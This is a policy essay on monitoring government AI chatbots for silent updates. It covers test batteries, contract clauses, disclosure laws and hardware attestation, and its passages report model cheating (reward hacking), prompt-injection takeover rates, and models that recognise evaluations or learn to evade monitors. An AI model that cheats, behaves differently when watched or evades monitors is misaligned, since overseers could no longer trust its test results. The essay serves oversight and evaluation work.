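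Real use provides more evidence about the rarest failures than any test does, but users encounter those failures first. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests, a service that answers a million requests a day will produce about 100 failures daily.

### A monitoring programme for a benefits chatbot

Suppose a benefits agency gives its caseworkers a chatbot and wants to know whether it still behaves as it did when the agency approved it. The core of the monitoring would be a fixed set of tests for, say, ten behaviours, such as inventing a regulation, revealing another claimant's details, obeying instructions hidden in an uploaded letter, or treating two applicants differently when only their names differ. With 2,300 varied prompts for each behaviour, a full run produces 23,000 answers. Testers should send the prompts through the product that caseworkers use, with its system prompt and search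 tools, because testing the model alone would miss changes to the other parts. They also need to keep the grader fixed, for the same reason that FedRAMP guards the scanner's settings. If the grader has to change, they can regrade the old answers with the new one.

An independent assessor would add a few hundred hidden questions each month and retire them after use. New questions may be harder than last month's, so the assessor should put each set to both the current service and the approved version, if that version is still available. The assessor should then judge the service by the difference between the two scores.

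Reviewers would also read a random sample of real conversations. If they read 1,000 a week and find no invented regulations, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of that week's conversations contained one. Caseworkers' reports cover faults too rare for this sample to catch, at least those a person would notice. Caseworkers quickly report a stray Thai word but may not report flattery. Each confirmed report should become a new item in the battery.

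The agency should set its thresholds before it sees any results. Suppose it has approved the service on the basis of a 1% failure rate for one behaviour. It could decide that 35 or more failures in 2,300 trials will block an update, or trigger a rollback if the update is already live. If the true rate is still 1%, the test will produce that many failures about 1% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the agency would catch the change about 96% of the time. This is better than the 80% above because the agency is comparing one version with a fixed limit rather than with another uncertain estimate. Across ten behaviours, about one harmless update in ten would still reach at least one limit, so a quick second run makes sense before anyone restores the old version. One confirmed case of a grave failure, such as an agent overwriting a claimant's record, should be enough to switch off the tool.

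FedRAMP's impact scale would not supply these thresholds. It measures interrupted service and compromised data, and its lowest category of harm includes "minor inconveniences such as reduced performance". If a model invented a regulation and a claimant lost her benefits as a result, the incident might well rate N0 or N1. Rollback also depends on the provider keeping the old version ready to run, which the change rules don't require.

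### Two public trackers of cheating

Outside organisations already run the same tests on many companies' models. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker covers 17 benchmarks, on subjects including manipulative design, wasteful use of tokens and ideological bias. Gray Swan pays for the public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. It is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose models it tests. The collaboration has not obviously helped Nvidia.

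The tracker measures "reward hacking" by how often an agent exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. It measures prompt injection by how often attackers who hide instructions in material that a model reads can take it over within 15 attacks.

| Model | Cheating, 25 scenarios | Taken over within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | |
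| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | | 94.3% |

Differences this large are probably real, but the small numbers need more care. If the 25 scenarios carry equal weight, an average of 0.8% could come from a model that never cheats in 24 of them and cheats 20% of the time in the last. An agency whose work resembled that last scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests. The injection figures depend on the limit of 15 attacks. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would take over Gemini 4 Argon about 14% of the time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their success rate could be higher.

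In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan advises aiming for a cheating rate "very close to 0%" because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 100 such opportunities would be more likely than not to cheat at least once.

CheatBench, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives quite different figures from Gray Swan's test. In October 2026, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score on CheatBench, with a cheating rate of 11%. On Gray Swan's test its rate was only 4.1%, yet several OpenAI models did better. Both figures may be right, since the two organisations set different tasks, but a certificate for "a cheating rate below 5%" would mean nothing unless it named the test. Mantas Mazeika, who co-authored CheatBench,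 told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the problem. If so, a provider could make a published score obsolete without changing the model, by deleting that line from its system prompt.

Public trackers are therefore most useful for comparing models and identifying faults that a buyer should test for. To detect a silent update, somebody has to run the same set of tests repeatedly on the specific service the agency uses.

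### NIST's overlays and CAISI's transcript reviews

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been adapting its 800-53 catalogue to AI through control overlays. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adjusts them to it. NIST's August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for five situations, including generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents working together.

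The overlays adapt a catalogue of security controls to AI systems, so their monitoring is also about security. Control CA-7, on continuous monitoring, lets the organisation choose what it measures, how often, and how it responds. An agency could reasonably measure how often prompt-injection attacks succeed, since a successful attack can leak data. It would be harder to justify measuring how often a model flatters users or invents regulations under a security control.

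Any behavioural monitor will face the problem that agents can reach the right answer in the wrong way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST has worked on this problem. In what CAISI calls solution contamination, an agent solves a test task with information it was not supposed to have and would not have in real work. CAISI searched transcripts from its earlier evaluations with an automated review tool, and people then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI warns that the tool may have missed other cases and that the figures are not absolute claims about any model. The UK's AISI similarly tested its automated monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it misses, and presents its rates as lower bounds.

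CAISI had collected those transcripts for other purposes. An agency that keeps its chatbot's logs could likewise search them when it discovers a new kind of fault, to find out when the fault began.

### Tuning to the test

Providers will eventually see the fixed battery of tests and may train on it, even without meaning to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures that tests reveal. Gray Swan's explanation of reward hacking, quoted by TechRadar, also applies here: if training rewards only passing, the model may learn to pass without doing the work. An agent with web access may find the published answers.

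Hidden questions are the usual remedy for tuning to a fixed test battery, and they help as long as they stay hidden. A question sent to a provider's servers can end up in its logs, so the assessor should use each one only once. If the service keeps improving on the fixed battery but not on the hidden questions, the provider has probably tuned to the battery. Some tuning is harmless or even welcome. If a provider trains its model not to invent regulations and its scores on the hidden questions also rise, the battery has led to a useful improvement.

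### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from evaluations. On a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. Recognising a test also affects behaviour. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation than when it did not.

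Those models are old by now, and their successors are probably better at spotting tests. Mazeika told IT Brew that models detect that they are being monitored, and that reinforcement learning can inadvertently teach them to evade the monitors. The bound on failures calculated above, from thirty thousand trials without a failure, covers situations like those trials. If the model can distinguish the trials from real work, the bound may not apply to real work.

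A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for some faults than for others. Noticing a test doesn't help a model avoid a routing error or supply a fact it doesn't know, so tests for ordinary mistakes remain useful. Tests for cheating, deception or deliberate underperformance lose more of their value. A failure is still informative, since a model that cheats when it suspects a test would presumably do no better unobserved, but a pass is weak evidence without other support. Testers can make the prompts more realistic by basing them on actual casework, and can compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in sampled conversations. A much higher rate in real use would be a warning, although it might only mean that the real work is harder.

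### Privacy and small samples

Sampling real conversations means someone reads what government employees typed. A caseworker's question, for example, may contain a claimant's medical history. These prompts are federal customer data under FedRAMP's definition, so a provider can't treat them as ordinary test material. Similar privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for its three bugs.

The agency can do the reading itself, inside its own systems, and send the provider only counts and rewritten examples. Automated graders can also run where the data is stored. Telemetry such as reply length, refusal rate and tool errors is easier to share because FedRAMP's definition of customer data excludes it, though an agency's contract may still protect it. Anyone plotting reply length would have noticed when GPT-4's average answer to the prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters to four, but the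 same plot might not have revealed flattery.

Keeping the data inside each agency makes the samples smaller. If a fault occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, an office with 500 conversations a week would see it about once every 20 weeks and would probably dismiss it as a one-off. Twenty such offices that pooled their counts would see it about once a week. They could share these counts through an existing FedRAMP channel. Providers in Classes B to D must let agencies comment on each three-monthly report and must circulate an anonymised summary of the comments, and those rules don't limit the comments to security.

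## Contract terms and laws triggered by a model change

FedRAMP's notices cover changes in a service's security. An agency that also wants notice of changes in a chatbot's behavior has to require it in its contract. In October 2026 GSA introduced a standard clause for this, GSAR 552.239-7001. It requires a vendor to give notice when a change makes a model more biased, less truthful or less constrained, even if the agency's data doesn't move. Laws in Europe, California and New York also impose duties when a model changes, but mostly when its weights change.

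### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 6 March. The draft required a contractor to make a reasonable effort to let the government use the old and new versions of a model side by side before replacing the old one, for at least 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. If the contractor found that a change had weakened the model's guardrails or made its answers less truthful, it had seven days to report the change. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor had evaluated it and any harm found.

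Vendors objected strongly, and GSA published a second draft on 17 June. It issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, which lets an agency apply new purchasing rules before it completes a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add the clause to its standing price schedule in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

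| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any for AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data | Those in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Notice before a planned change | 30 days, for material changes to the AI systems disclosed or their suppliers | 30 days, including for adding, replacing or materially changing a model | 30 days for a material change, such as adding or replacing a model |
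| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort, 30 or 15 days | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable efforts, 30 or 15 days, with a weaker rule for third-party models |
| Notice of worse behaviour | 7 days after identifying it | 7 days after identifying it | 7 days after identifying it, if the change is material |
| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
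| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set in each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

The main duties therefore survived both rounds of comment, as did the government's right to run its own automated tests. In March the contractor had to supply the tools for those tests, but Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that it now has to make only "best efforts" to do so.

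The GSA clause's 30-day notice requirement is much stricter than FedRAMP's rule, which usually lets a provider report a new model on its existing servers after the change. If the clause had governed ChatGPT when GPT-5.6 reached agencies on 10 July 2026, OpenAI would have had to notify them by 10 June, about two weeks before it unveiled the model. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) mentions separate rules for emergency changes, which matter for repairs like OpenAI's weekend edit to the sycophantic GPT-4o.

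### Which changes are material

The contractor is the first to decide whether a change is reportable, since it has to recognise the change and send the notice. The June draft required it to report "any change" that materially increased bias, decreased guardrails or degraded performance. On a strict reading, "materially" applied only to bias, so even a slight weakening of a guardrail was reportable. The final wording, quoted by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, covers a "material change that materially increases" bias or has one of the other effects, so the change itself must now be material too.

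This could matter a good deal for small edits. A vendor might argue that a one-sentence edit to a system prompt is not a material change, whatever its effects. An agency would answer that the effects are what make a change material, and that an edit that makes a chatbot praise Hitler clearly qualifies. The agency has the better argument, but the vendor could withhold notice until the dispute is settled.

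The clause covers behaviour that FedRAMP's rules leave out. The edit that apparently caused Grok's antisemitic replies increased bias and removed a behavioural constraint, so under the clause a vendor that noticed would have had to report it within a week. Abraham and Bucknall complain that AI governance frameworks often use words like "material" and "substantial" without defining when disclosure is due. GSA does list the effects that require a report, but it gives no figure for how much worse a model must get before one is due.

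### When the seven days begin

The notice period starts on the day the contractor identifies the change, which may be long after users first encounter it. OpenAI had identified the sycophancy in GPT-4o by Sunday 27 April 2025, when it edited the system prompt. Notice under the clause would have been due by 4 May, so it could have met the deadline and still reached an agency about five days after OpenAI had restored the old model.

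The seven days arguably began before the release, if an in-house tester's impression that the model "felt" slightly off counts as identifying a change. But if the contractor must first confirm the effect with measurements, the seven days might not begin for weeks.

Under that second reading, a contractor benefits from testing less, because it can't report a decline it never measured. The June draft partly addressed this by requiring regular evaluation of the system's outputs against verified factual sources, as quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA replaced all the bias and accuracy duties with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. GSA probably removed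 the regular evaluation requirement as part of that change.

An agency can trigger the deadline itself by running its own tests and sending the contractor the results, because the contractor would then have difficulty claiming that it had identified nothing. This makes the right to test more useful than it appears, at least for agencies that have tests to run.

### What a reseller can know

Many federal contractors sell AI services built on another company's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents such firms, told GSA that they have no leverage to get advance notice from a model's developer and often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. It asked GSA to limit the notices to what a contractor knows or could reasonably discover. BSA went further, arguing that the clause should apply only to model developers because companies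 that only deliver a service built on a model were unlikely to be able to comply.

The seven-day rule may give the agency little protection here. In an invented case, a developer loosens a safety classifier on 1 March without announcing it. The reseller's customers start complaining on the 20th, and the reseller confirms the change with its own tests on the 25th. Its notice is due seven days later, on 1 April. If the reseller gives notice that day, it has met its deadline, but the agency has already used the altered service for a month.

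GSA made some concessions to these objections. A contractor now has to make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, where the June draft had required "due diligence" over everyone who built or ran the model. Will reports that the duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. That includes a developer whose servers process an agency's queries, so the reseller has to pass the relevant terms on to it, but not a developer that only publishes its weights for download. This gap is less serious than it sounds because downloaded weights stay the same until the reseller replaces them.

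Passing terms on is hard, though. The Coalition warned that large developers sell on standard terms and don't negotiate with each customer. It suggested that GSA agree terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those that had accepted. This seems the most practical of the industry's proposals, since GSA buys for the whole government and a small reseller has almost no bargaining power. Legal 500 advises contractors to write the necessary reporting duties into their supplier agreements and notes that contractors remain responsible even for models they don't control.

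When a third party retires a model, a separate rule in the final clause requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of receiving the developer's notice and to make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava reports one such notice, in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot would retire on 30 November. A reseller bound by the clause could have waited until 7 October to pass this on, leaving the agency 54 days to test the replacement.

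A developer has to announce a model's retirement, however, because its customers' software will otherwise stop working. It can retune a model behind an alias without breaking that software, so the reseller may receive no notice to pass on.

### Using the tests and the power to suspend

Thirty days is enough for a well-prepared agency to test a new chatbot. The benefits agency in the monitoring example could run its 23,000 prompts in that time at fewer than 800 a day, or in the 15 days allowed for a minor version at about 1,500 a day. An agency that begins writing its tests when the notice arrives will probably run out of time. Zava similarly argues that an evaluation window is of no use to an agency without its own test suite.

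The March draft did not define "major" or "minor", and developers number their models as they like. GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things users had not asked for, although it was numbered like a minor update. OpenAI gave its updates to GPT-4o no new number. A contract could avoid disputes over what counts as major or minor by setting one period for any new snapshot.

The agency also needs to test the service that its staff use. Zava recommends trying the testing route during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model won't show how that service behaves. Vendors can also withdraw testing tools. OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation dashboard to shut down on 30 November, the same day as the Claude retirement.

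The government's right to test removes a legal obstacle that other customers still face. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine model providers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or barred competitive uses in a way that might discourage outside evaluation. The GSA clause overrides a contractor's commercial terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

Stakeholders still disagree about what the government may test for. The clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what the last phrase meant. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thought the final version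 left less room for political pressure on vendors than the drafts had. The vague wording also creates a practical problem for notices about changed behaviour, because a vendor cannot tell whether a retrained model has become more "ideological" without knowing how the agency would measure it.

In March, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks secret, which prevents vendors from training on them. Under the June draft, however, the government had to give a contractor written notice and enough information to understand a finding of bias before the contractor became liable for decommissioning costs (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). An agency could satisfy both aims by disclosing the questions a model failed and then retiring them.

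An agency that can suspend use "at any time" does not have to prove a performance problem first. Suspension protects claimants from a faulty chatbot, but it also takes the tool away from every caseworker, and the March draft gave the agency no right to have the previous model restored. The 30-day overlap between the old model and its successor helps only if the agency finds the fault before the old model is gone.

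### When the law requires new documents or tests

The GSA clause binds companies whose government contracts include it. The laws below apply more widely, but they mostly concern severe risks and large models.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation. A company that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is one-third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or one-third of 10²⁵ for one classed as posing systemic risk. A company above the threshold has to document its modification, and takes on further duties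 if the model poses systemic risk.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original training compute. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and an integrator fine-tunes it three times over on 50,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning processes 150 million tokens. Because compute grows roughly in proportion to the tokens processed, the integrator uses about 0.0015% of the original amount, and the one-third threshold is more than 20,000 times higher. Yet OpenAI traced some of GPT-6 Astra's invented restrictions to a single fine-tuning dataset. The one-third rule is a poor guide to whether a model behaves differently, though it is a reasonable way to decide who has in effect built a new model.

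The rule also does not apply when a provider changes its own model. The guidelines treat such changes as part of the same model's lifecycle, during which the provider must keep its documentation up to date.

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must update their report on a model that poses systemic risk if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The code's examples of changes that could undermine it include further training, access to more tools and a larger computing allowance for each request. A provider that deliberately makes such a change must finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. Providers must also normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

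California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The developer therefore sets its own threshold, as a contractor does in practice under the GSA clause, but outsiders can read it and compare it with what the company later does.

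New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, including the trigger for modified models. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring reports that the state's attorney general announced a new unit in November to lead enforcement of the act.

| Rule | Trigger | What the company must do | Changes to a prompt, classifier or tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Modifying another company's model with over one-third of its training compute | Take on a provider's duties for the modification | Missed |
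| EU Code of Practice | The case for accepting a systemic risk is materially undermined | Reassess the risk and update the model report | Covered if they affect a systemic risk enough |
| California SB 53 | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Probably missed |
| New York RAISE Act | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | Probably missed |

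The EU guidelines don't cover these changes because the changes involve almost no training. The American laws probably don't cover them either, because a "frontier model" is something a developer trains, and a modified version most naturally means one with different weights. A developer could choose a broader definition in its published framework, but it has little reason to, since each additional change that qualifies means another report.

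Only the Code of Practice clearly extends to tools and computing allowances, but it is limited to systemic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A chatbot that starts inventing benefits regulations could harm thousands of claimants without changing a provider's assessment of any systemic risk.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose a broader test with three triggers, any of which could create a duty to disclose the change or evaluate the system again. The first is a change in capability, meaning what the system can do. The second is behavioural drift, a change in how the system acts, such as refusing less often or making up more facts. The third is a change the provider makes to the system's components, regardless of test results.

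To see how they would work together, suppose the provider of the benefits chatbot keeps the same weights but shortens the system prompt, loosens a classifier that had been blocking harmless letters, and adds a tool that can edit claimants' records. The thresholds, duties and results in this table are invented for illustration and are not Abraham and Bucknall's.

| Trigger | Threshold | Result | Duty if met |
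|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Any change to the weights, system prompt, classifiers, router or tools | Three changes: met | Publish a dated entry and run the standard tests |
| Behavioural drift | 35 or more failures in 2,300 prompts on any behaviour | 51 failures, up from 23, on obeying instructions hidden in a letter: met | Send customers the results and fix the fault before release |
| Capability | Success on 200 difficult computer tasks rises by 10 percentage points | Up 7 points, from 20% to 27%: not met | Carry out a full new safety evaluation before release |

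The component trigger comes first because it needs no measurement, and the tests it requires supply the figures for the other two triggers. In this case, the tests show that the updated chatbot, which can now edit records, obeys hidden instructions more than twice as often as before, so the provider would have to hold the update back.

Existing rules would treat the same update in very different ways. The update uses no training compute and does not change the weights, so the EU guidelines would not apply, and the state laws probably would not either. Under FedRAMP's rules, the new tool would most likely count as a transformative change because of its effect on data, and the provider would have to give six weeks' warning. Under the GSA clause, the provider would have to give notice within seven days of seeing the 51 failures, if it had run the test.

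### Setting the thresholds

The capability result offers limited reassurance, because the true increase could well exceed the threshold. With 200 independent tasks for each version, the 95% range around the seven-point rise runs from a fall of one point to a rise of 15.

A threshold equal to the change one wants to catch will miss that change about half the time, because the measured figure is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Lowering the threshold to five points would catch a true rise from 20% to 30% about 88% of the time, but would also give a false alarm for about 11% of updates that changed nothing. With 800 tasks, the same threshold would catch 99% of such rises and give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. A regulator that sets a threshold but not the number of tasks therefore leaves most of the decision to the provider.

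The right thresholds also depend on how much work each trigger creates. Adding a dated entry to a public log takes little work, so a provider can reasonably do it for every edit. A full evaluation may take weeks, and requiring one for each edit would bring back the delays of FedRAMP's old approval process.

### How providers could game them

A provider could split a large change into small ones that each stay below the threshold. The remedy is to measure every update against the last fully evaluated version, just as for gradual drift in the monitoring tests.

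It is harder to stop a provider from moving a change outside the list of components. The provider could put an instruction in a document that the service retrieves with every question instead of adding it to the system prompt. A broader definition that covers any text the provider adds to a user's request would close that gap, but it would also cover ordinary updates to a search index. Providers could also bury an important edit among hundreds of trivial log entries, although customers could filter the log by component.

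A provider that chooses its own tests can leave out a behaviour it expects to get worse, or may not think to test for it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so neither a drift trigger nor a capability trigger would have caught the GPT-4o update. The component trigger would have caught it because the weights changed. Sycophancy would not have appeared in the entry, but a customer who noticed it the following week could have connected it with the model change on 25 April.

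Abraham and Bucknall also propose a legal safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking, which would protect outside researchers from terms of service that forbid it. Those researchers could test behaviours the provider had left out. They might also find drift on a day when the provider had logged no change, which would be a good reason to ask what it had altered.

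## Checking which model is being served

A researcher who finds drift on a day with no log entry still has to show that the service no longer matches the version somebody evaluated. A certificate also depends on being able to link the service to the evaluated version. Suppose an assessor tests a chatbot in March and reports that it invents regulations in fewer than 1% of answers. A caseworker who relies on that figure in June needs a way to connect the version the assessor tested with the one now answering questions, but most customers of AI services have only the provider's word for that connection. Abraham and Bucknall call it the chain of custody, the police term for the record of who has held a piece of evidence.

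### What providers publish

Abraham and Bucknall measured the problem with their Silent Updates Scorecard. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve several developers' models, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI. The scorecard rates the developers on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, and the hosts on four separate questions. One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not rescore the companies. Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples wherever every company got a zero.

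The nine developers averaged 44% of the available points. They did well on publishing information and badly on connecting it to the service.

| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
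| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores for several variants, but OpenAI does not state which snapshot produced them. The card lists the scores under the product-line names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers can call a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". An outsider who measured a different refusal rate on that snapshot could not tell whether OpenAI's figure was wrong or belonged to another model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has the same problem over a longer period. DeepSeek's changelog lets readers work out which release was current on a given date, but an undated safety score for "deepseek-chat" could belong to any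 of ten releases.

Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it evaluated is the one customers use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed identifier. Anthropic earned only partial credit because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. That is a cautious way to report a danger, but those figures don't describe the released snapshot.

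The scorecard question on verification is whether an outsider can map the model in the API to a published evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall gave a zero because the identifier in an API response is only the provider's own statement, and nothing public confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers match it. On a more generous reading of the question, Anthropic's fixed identifiers already make that mapping possible. Abraham and Bucknall did not find that any company was serving the wrong model, but they argue that a customer could not tell if one were, whether through deceit or through a mistake such as Anthropic's routing error.

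### Content hashes

A provider can use a hash to identify its files exactly without publishing them. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that has the same hash as the first. If the assessor records the hash of the weights in March, and the file on the server in June has the same hash, the weights are the same. Nobody can learn anything useful about the weights from the hash, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it.

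A certificate for behaviour would need hashes of everything else that shapes the answers: the system prompt, the classifiers, the tool definitions, the serving software and its settings. The provider could list these hashes in one file and hash the file to get a single identifier for the whole configuration. Editing one line of the prompt would then change the identifier. Prompts are short enough that an outsider could guess likely wordings and check them against the hash, so the provider should add a secret random string to each prompt before hashing it. Some components can't be hashed, such as the live web that Perplexity searches, although Perplexity can hash the code that runs the search.

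Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions callable. Together AI is the only one of the seven that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Abraham and Bucknall infer that the other hosts could do the same and have chosen not to, which seems right, at least for open models. A reported hash prevents honest confusion about which files a name refers to, but it is still the host's own claim, and a host could display the correct hash while running something cheaper to save money.

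### Hardware attestation

Stronger evidence can come from the processor, through a procedure called attestation. Some processors can run software in a "trusted execution environment", a region of encrypted memory that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter. When the software starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A customer can check the signature remotely and compare the hash with that of the approved software.

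Attesting a machine doesn't necessarily attest the model it runs. The signed hash normally covers the software that the machine starts with, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that many operators don't include the model file. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system in which the signature on the software also covers the model. The attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and a loader compares the downloaded files with those hashes before the model can start.

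Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete chain from evaluation to service, for a provider and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. A trusted environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key and signs a statement covering both.
2. The provider checks the statement and encrypts its weights so that only this environment can read them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions.
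3. The environment runs the tests and produces one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and questions to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log.
5. To serve users, another trusted environment fetches that statement, loads the provider's model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match.
6. Each user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed statement linking the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

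This arrangement also lets the assessor reuse hidden test questions on the next version, because the provider never sees them.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Amazon's ordinary processors, because the protected environment could not use a graphics processor (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The audit therefore cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. (Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches the cost of the unprotected processors.) If the benefits agency ran its 23,000 prompts this way, with answers of 200 tokens, it would pay about $270, and one machine would take 29 days. A GPU would take just over six hours and cost less than $6.

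The prototype also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. An optional preliminary stage does this inside a trusted environment and signs a record that the small version came from the large one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could then serve the large version and treat the audit of the small one as a valid approximation. A certifier should be reluctant to accept this, because the compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly and the GPU version 58.9%. A difference in context size explains part of the gap, but the gap is wide enough to treat the two versions as different models.

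Newer GPUs support trusted environments directly, and most of the slowdown has gone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared a model served from an Nvidia H100 with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput by 15% with a single user but by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a busy service runs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1–3% on the later B200 with careful configuration, and 30–40% with the serving software's default settings. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not measure start-up time or attestation itself, but their lower figure agrees with the H100 result.

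Cost is no longer much of a reason for a large provider not to offer attested inference, and the bigger obstacle is availability. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon Bedrock offers attested inference to customers who call models through its API, though both companies sell the underlying technology.

### What attestation leaves unproved

Attestation replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker or cloud company that signs the statements. Researchers have broken trusted environments, for example by observing side effects of a computation from outside. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so each user can choose which signature to believe. However, a single broken environment could then leak the model's weights or the audit questions.

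A signed statement also covers only the machine that produced it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose users can verify that a particular safety filter checked each reply. The filter's code ran in a trusted environment, and verification caught every simulated attempt to alter the code, the statement or the reply. But the agent reached its model, GPT-5.1, through an ordinary API, and it could also call outside tools such as web search. The attested code shows which services the agent contacts and how, but not what those services run. Many AI products sold to agencies work this way.

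A provider with thousands of servers could also attest one of them for the auditor and route customers to the rest. Customers are protected only if their software checks a fresh statement with every session or reply, as in the last step of the audit design.

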